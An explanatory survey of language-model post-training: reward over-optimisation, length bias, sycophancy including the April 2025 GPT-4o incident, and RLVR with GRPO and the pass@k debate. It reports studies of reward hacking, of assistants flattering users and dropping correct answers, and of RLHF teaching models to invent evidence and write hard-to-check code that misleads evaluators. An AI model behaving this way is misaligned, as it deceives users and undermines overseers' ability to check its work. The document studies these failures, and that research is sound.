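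Users can also judge a model's confidence by sampling several answers and seeing whether they agree. This works less well when post-training has made the samples alike. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy by 24%, but the Think model's by only 0.4%. The Think model was already right 93% of the time, but when it was wrong, its other samples would seldom have revealed the error. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common answer lowered the accuracy of every version, because the samples tended to agree on the same misconception.

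RLHF can make a model express too much uncertainty. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labelers rewarded hedging because their instructions encouraged humility.

The TruthfulQA scores suggest that this caution often extended to questions the model could answer well. When the prompt told the largest RLHF model (without the pre-training updates) to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, its share of truthful answers rose from 75.5% to 94.4%, but the share that were both truthful and informative fell from 75.2% to 58.8%. The model therefore stopped giving good answers to at least 16% of the questions.

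### Comparing the networks themselves

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows how extreme the narrowing can be. On prompts for which a model should pick evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. For some prompts, the top option's raw score was more than 14 points above the alternative's, which means odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature, the usual way to make outputs more random, hardly helps in these cases, because even a temperature of 2 would leave odds of about 1,100 to one. The paper traces the problem to post-training for following instructions. The same models could describe the right distribution in words, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found with their prompts.

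The study of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, described above, suggests that post-training strengthens mechanisms the base model already has. But it covers only one kind of behaviour, and because it compares a base model only with a finished one, it can't separate the effects of preference training from those of training on demonstrations. Comparing the published Olmo 3 checkpoints from just before and just after DPO could isolate the effects of preference training.

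## How preference training goes wrong

Preference training optimises a policy against an estimate of what people want, and every such estimate contains errors. An output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds of output more likely. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus a random error, both normally distributed with the same spread. If an output scores 2 points above average, its expected true reward is only 1 point above average, and the other point is error. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its measured reward without doing what developers wanted the reward to measure.

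Preference training can go wrong because the reward model mispredicts which output labelers would choose, or because the labelers themselves choose the worse output. More comparisons help the reward model predict labelers' choices, but even a perfect predictor would reproduce their mistakes.

### Reward over-optimisation

To measure how far a policy can safely optimise a reward model, researchers need to know the true reward throughout training, but paying people to judge that many outputs is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" model, treating its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion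 parameters, on these labels, and optimised a policy against each proxy with PPO or best-of-n sampling.

As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score fitted these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

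The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at the start, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the gain. Both coefficients differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, where it has risen by 0.6. By the usual estimate, this takes about 150 samples. Choosing the best of 22,000 samples raises the divergence to 9 and cuts the gain to 0.45, which is no better than choosing the best of 6.

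Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is strong evidence for the formula, at least in their setting.

One of their prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 samples and an answer about a tornado from 100. The change raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 samples, the proxy picked a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too, but the researchers treat its scores as the truth. They acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

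Random error alone can't explain why the gold score falls. In the example with equal spreads, the true reward keeps rising, though half as fast as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

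#### Limiting the KL divergence

The standard remedy is to keep the policy close to its starting point with a KL penalty. In these experiments, the penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner. The gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it, so developers could have got the same result by ending the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

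DPO also suffers from overoptimization, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods.

The right limit depends on how much data the reward model has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a simplified model in which a policy picks from many possible responses and learns about their quality only from $M$ comparisons. If $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

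$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Letting the policy move further than about $\log M$ therefore brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, the limit should rise by only about 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues tested this rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. As predicted, the best gold score grew very slowly with the amount of data, even when noise had reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy without noise, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. They selected or reweighted sampled outputs rather than training a policy, and have not yet tested the rule on human preferences.

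#### Fresh comparisons and ensembles

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model before continuing. Christiano and colleagues avoided the endless volleys in Pong this way. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, or about $1.39\,\beta d$ for four rounds. The estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers didn't run the rounds to test either assumption.

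The comparisons need to be new. When Gao and colleagues trained a reward model with four passes over the same comparisons, the gold score didn't improve, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Another option is an ensemble of separately trained reward models. Their scores are combined, for example by taking the lowest, so that the policy gets a high reward only if the models agree. The policy then gains less from an error that only one model makes. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited by Aouad and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. An ensemble can't correct an error that all its models share, and models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors.

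### Length bias

The best-documented error that reward models share is a bias toward longer answers. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) later examined how much of the improvement from RLHF is really an increase in length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated preferences.

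PPO raised the reward on all three. To control for length, the researchers grouped outputs into 20-token length bands and compared the reward before and after PPO within each band. They also ran PPO with a reward based only on how close the output was to a target length. Simulated judges built from OpenAI's models compared the results with the supervised model's outputs.

| Preference data | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, normal PPO | Win rate, length-only reward |
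|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, most of the reward gain from PPO came from longer outputs. Only about 2% of the gain remained when outputs of equal length were compared, though this figure is rough because outputs from before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept outputs shorter, 15% remained.

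The length-only reward did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. This reflects poorly on the reward models, but it doesn't show that the judges cared only about length. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight outputs from the supervised model won just 48% of comparisons, even though those outputs averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 after length-only training. Training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers. The simulated judges may also favour length.

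The preference data favored longer outputs only slightly, in 56% of comparisons for WebGPT, 60% for Stack and 63% for RLCD. But the reward models' scores had correlations with length of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. The researchers found that the reward models learned little from most comparisons and made confident predictions mainly on a few easy ones, where the longer output was usually preferred. The reward models therefore favored length more strongly than the data did, and the policy then raised its reward by writing longer outputs.

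None of the remedies tested worked on all three datasets. Tripling the KL penalty shortened WebGPT outputs to 120 tokens, but judges preferred them to normal PPO's only 45% of the time. Penalising length often stopped the reward from improving at all. Balancing the data, so that longer and shorter outputs won equally often, worked very well on Stack, where outputs became shorter than the supervised model's and judges preferred them to normal PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same change reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance, which suggests that it had mostly learned to favour length. On RLCD, the reward model still favoured longer outputs after balancing.

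*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length in DPO changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but over-optimisation remained and may have become worse. Even when a policy can't gain from length, it can still exploit other errors.

### Sycophancy

A reward model can also fail because it has learned people's preferences accurately. This can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When the user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user doubted a correct answer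 and asked "Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and changed it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To test whether human feedback rewards this behaviour, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data using 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. They then used the features to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that a response would be chosen. People also preferred truthful responses, other things being equal.

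No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can turn a small bias in people's choices into a large bias in the policy's behaviour. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24 in the Bradley–Terry model. With a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured response by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11.

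Sharma and colleagues also compared well-written responses that confirmed a user's mistaken belief with responses that corrected it. People and reward models usually preferred the correction, but sometimes chose the sycophantic response. When the researchers optimised outputs against Claude 2's reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, probably because the model also rewarded several other qualities.

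A more recent paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), examined three public preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. People's choices therefore reward undue agreement only in some situations.

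#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

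OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the new signal contributed.

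OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. A trial of whether users like a model is a poor check if the model was trained partly on user approval, because the same bias affects the trial and the training.

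OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch even when user trials look good, and let some volunteers try new models early.

Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a written list of what a good response should do. In a simple version of this, Sharma and colleagues inserted an explicit request for truthfulness into the conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored the responses. Best-of-n sampling gave more truthful responses with this setup than with the original reward model. However, a rubric helps only if training gives it enough weight. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

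#### Measurements from 2026

Sycophancy remains common in open models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) gave models philosophy questions along with the user's opinion, and found that Gemma 2 27B sided with the user 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B did so 84% of the time. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

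These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Gemma 2 had a 93% bias towards whichever answer came first, so researchers had to ask every question in both orders. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* also reports that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of a statement changes the results substantially, and that researchers often use automatic judges without checking them against people's perceptions of sycophancy.

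*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three small open models. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The opinion test measures how often a model agrees with the user's stated views, with 50% being neutral. ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as reassuring users who are in the wrong or accepting a doubtful premise. The table gives the scores as percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

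| Test | Model | Base | Supervised | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
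| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the increase in opinion and social sycophancy came earlier, usually during supervised tuning. The largest later increase, 11.7 points on Olmo 3's opinion test, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which doesn't use human preferences.

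These results are good evidence that a model can become sycophantic without preference training, but they don't rule out human preferences as a cause. Much of the supervised data came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so the small models may have learned sycophancy by imitating them. Yang and colleagues also looked for a direction in each network's internal state that corresponds to sycophancy. In all three families, the preferred responses in the preference data scored higher along this direction than the rejected ones. Developers need to check their demonstrations as well as their comparisons, because correcting the comparisons alone would leave most of the sycophancy in place. However, the study covered only three small open models, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

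### Answers that mislead evaluators

Sycophancy is often easy to notice when a user knows the right answer, but wrong answers that look right are harder to deal with. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes such answers more common. They used 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks whose correct answers they knew.

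In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. The researchers trained one model with a reward model based on general chat preferences, and another with a reward model based on judgements of arguments about such passages. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had relied on similar tests.

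RLHF made evaluators approve more outputs, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. To check whether the outputs themselves had become more convincing, Wen and colleagues looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after.

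The reading models learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Nobody deliberately rewarded deception, but training will favour a persuasive wrong answer if it gets the same reward as a correct one and is easier to produce.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. Reading 5,000 tokens takes most people about 15 minutes, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. But many people who use or rate chatbots are also in a hurry, and as models take on harder work, even careful evaluators will be less able to check everything.

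The reading experiment offers some evidence on whether giving labelers more time would help. Its task-specific reward model was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit, yet this model produced the largest rise in evaluators' errors. The labelers had judged arguments by people and GPT-4, however, so the reward model may have failed on the new policy's arguments even if the labels were good. A fairer test would have untimed labelers compare the new policy's arguments.

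Wen and colleagues also tried to use the network's internal state to detect misleading outputs. Their probe (a small classifier) had detected planted bad behaviour in another model almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on outputs from ordinary RLHF. Detecting deception that researchers planted is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch misleading outputs that training produces by accident.

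A more direct remedy for the programs would have been to reward only those that passed every test. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, but the reward used only two. Using them all would have made the reward match the study's measure of correctness, without asking labelers to judge any code.

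## Replacing human judges with automatic checks in language models

If a programming problem comes with enough tests, a computer can run them all and nobody has to judge the model's code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) extends this to any task where a program can recognise a correct output. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 if the output meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the objective as

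$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[V(x,y)\right], \qquad V(x,y) \in \{0,1\}$$

where $V$ is the verifier. An average of ones and zeros is a success rate, so RLVR maximises the share of problems that the model solves in a single attempt.

The Allen Institute for AI introduced RLVR as a new final stage of training in *Tulu 3* (2024), after supervised tuning and preference training.

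### What a program can check

For a mathematics problem, the model has to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and the verifier extracts it and compares it with a reference answer. For code, the verifier runs the model's program on test cases. If the model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the rules. Proofs in ordinary prose are much harder to check, so *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) left them out of its training data.

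A program can also check some instructions about form. Suppose a user asks for a description of autumn in 40 to 60 words, without commas. A few lines of Python can check both constraints:

```python
def reward(response):
    n_words = len(response.split())
    return int(40 <= n_words <= 60 and "," not in response)
```

The function splits the response at the spaces, counts the pieces and returns 1 only if the response meets both constraints. It would return 1 for the word "leaf" repeated fifty times, because it doesn't check whether the response describes autumn. It can also reject a good response. It counts a dash with spaces around it as a word, so a 60-word description with one such dash gets 0.

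### Group relative policy optimisation

RLVR can use PPO, but many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers proposed as a simpler and cheaper method. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The current policy writes a group of $G$ outputs.
2. The verifier gives each output a reward, $r_1$ to $r_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
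4. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage of output $i$ and the full objective are

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

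Here $\rho_i$ is the output's probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The clipping and the KL penalty serve the same purposes as in PPO.

Suppose a group of four outputs gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only the first output had been correct, the average would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each incorrect output would then have an advantage of −0.58, and the correct one would have +1.73, because a success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer in the group.

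If all four outputs are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations usually add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The model therefore learns nothing from the group about which outputs to prefer. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that a model that never solves any of its training problems doesn't change, no matter how long it trains.

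This happens often. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 outputs will contain no correct one, and if it solves the problem 99% of the time, the same share will contain no wrong one. So the model learns mainly from problems that it solves some of the time.

The group average replaces PPO's value function, which is usually about as large as the policy. DeepSeek-AI also argues that a value function is hard to train on long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In its comparison on competition mathematics, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO's advantage is therefore mostly that it needs fewer computing resources and is more convenient to use.

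### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any demonstrations. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer. At each training step, the model wrote 16 outputs for each of 32 questions. The reward gave equal weight to two checks, one for a correct answer and one for marking off the reasoning in the required format. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned.

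Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The outputs became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The developers removed text that matched test questions from the training data but acknowledge that paraphrases may have remained. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the base model's training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result.

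The company says it didn't use learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it found that policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes more computation and complicates the pipeline. When it did train with a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. To make a more usable model, DeepSeek-AI started again from the base model and trained R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with automatic checks. One check measured the share of words in the right language, which kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance. DeepSeek-AI then returned to the base model and fine-tuned it on about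 800,000 examples, many of them correct solutions from the previous stage. The final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with learned reward models.

| Test | R1-Zero | First fine-tuning | RL with checks | Second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
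| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks raised the AIME score by 15 points, but raised the score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to general requests, by less than 6. The final stage, which added the learned reward models, raised the AlpacaEval score by more than 25 points. R1 therefore used automatic checks for mathematics and code but depended on learned judgements for general requests.

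Developers have since spent far more on this kind of training. DeepSeek-AI estimates that training R1-Zero and R1, including creating the fine-tuning data, cost $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Xiaomi spent about nine times as much on reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model in 2026.

### New ability or greater reliability

R1-Zero's base model was pre-trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. DeepSeek-AI says that this lets the base model generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning can then pick out the good ones. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR does anything more than that.

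Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw a larger number of outputs, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if 2 of 8 outputs are correct, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. The estimate for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

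Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of hard quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, an easier set:

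| Training steps | Competition, pass@1 | Competition, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, pass@1 had more than doubled on both tests, while pass@256 had barely changed. Further training lowered pass@256 on the competition problems by more than 4 points. Six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. Adding a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the base model left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, so it didn't preserve the range of problems the model could solve.

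The base models could also solve most of the problems that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning. In contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate the stronger model's solutions, did much better than its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

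#### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Some researchers reply that these training runs were too short and used tasks that were too familiar. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), they argue that with new kinds of task and enough training, reinforcement learning can discover solutions that the base model didn't have. The falling pass@256 in the table above doesn't refute this, because the 450 training steps went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times each and so didn't test longer training on new problems.

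Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a different reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, and that reflects its true success rate, it is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can therefore raise pass@1 but hardly pass@256. It can also make the model's outputs more alike, which may leave the model unable to solve other problems. Between epochs 5 and 20 of their training run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

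Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A model trained with GRPO would have learned nothing from those problems. This experiment gave wrong answers a reward of −1, which presumably helped by making failed approaches less likely and others more likely. During ordinary training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times also became solvable, although a larger number stopped being solvable.

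That is good evidence that ordinary RLVR extends what a model can solve in practice, but it doesn't show that the solutions were new, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

The clearest cases of new ability come from experiments that give partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks that the starting model never solved. An all-or-nothing reward would have given the model no signal at the start, so training first rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, but that was enough for training to switch to rewarding only programs that passed them all. The model eventually solved nearly all of the tasks.

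*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model initially had about a 0.5% chance of producing the target behaviour, and all-or-nothing rewards failed to teach it. Rewards for partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. The paper presents this as a challenge to the idea that RLVR only selects from what the base model can do. But at 0.5% per attempt, the base model would have a 72% chance of showing the behaviour at least once in 256 attempts, so by the pass@256 standard it mostly had this ability already.

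*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how a model could become able to solve new problems just by getting more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a solution needs 50 correct steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. If errors are independent, it will solve the problem about once in 70,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve the long one about once in 13 attempts.

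The dispute is therefore partly about definitions. Zhao and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs often improves what the model can already do, and that stronger guidance can make hard-to-reach reasoning practical. This evidence seems to support both claims. Standard RLVR with all-or-nothing rewards mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, though the model can lose some of its rarer ones. With partial credit or problems of gradually increasing difficulty, a model can probably learn to solve tasks that it had no realistic chance of solving before.

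### What a pass@k crossover proves

A crossover occurs when the trained model does better with few attempts and the base model does better with many. A small invented example shows how training can cause one:

| | Problem A, success per attempt | Problem B, success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

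The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it has almost lost the ability to solve problem B. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts are most valuable on problems like B, since one attempt is usually enough on easy problems. A user also needs a way to pick the one correct answer out of 256. A program can do this for code with good tests, but nobody can for most other requests, so the base model's higher pass@256 has little practical value for those requests.

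A crossover shows that the trained model solves fewer test problems than the base model within a given number of attempts. The trained model may still have learned to solve new problems, because pass@k gives only the balance of gains and losses. In one experiment in *Flat-RLVR* (2026), the model trained with GRPO could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve, but it newly solved 5.4%. The overall score would not show most of this change, so researchers should report both gains and losses.

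Differences at large $k$ can also be due to very few problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do, after pass@64 for one Qwen3-14B checkpoint fell from 0.667 to 0.633. If the test set had 30 problems, those scores would fit 20 and 19 solved, a difference of one problem.

Not every experiment finds a crossover. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through training on GSM8K. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta still argue that training only made the model choose its best existing reasoning more often, partly because its internal ability to recognise planted errors didn't improve. The starting figure of 94.5% supports this for most of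 the problems, but the increase to 96.9% gives no reason to think that the base model could already solve the additional ones.

Some correct answers to mathematics problems are guesses, but guessing alone doesn't explain the crossover that Yue and colleagues found. They used 1,024 attempts on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked at random would be right at least once 64% of the time. The crossover remained when they removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning. They also found crossovers on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

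### Where automatic checks fail

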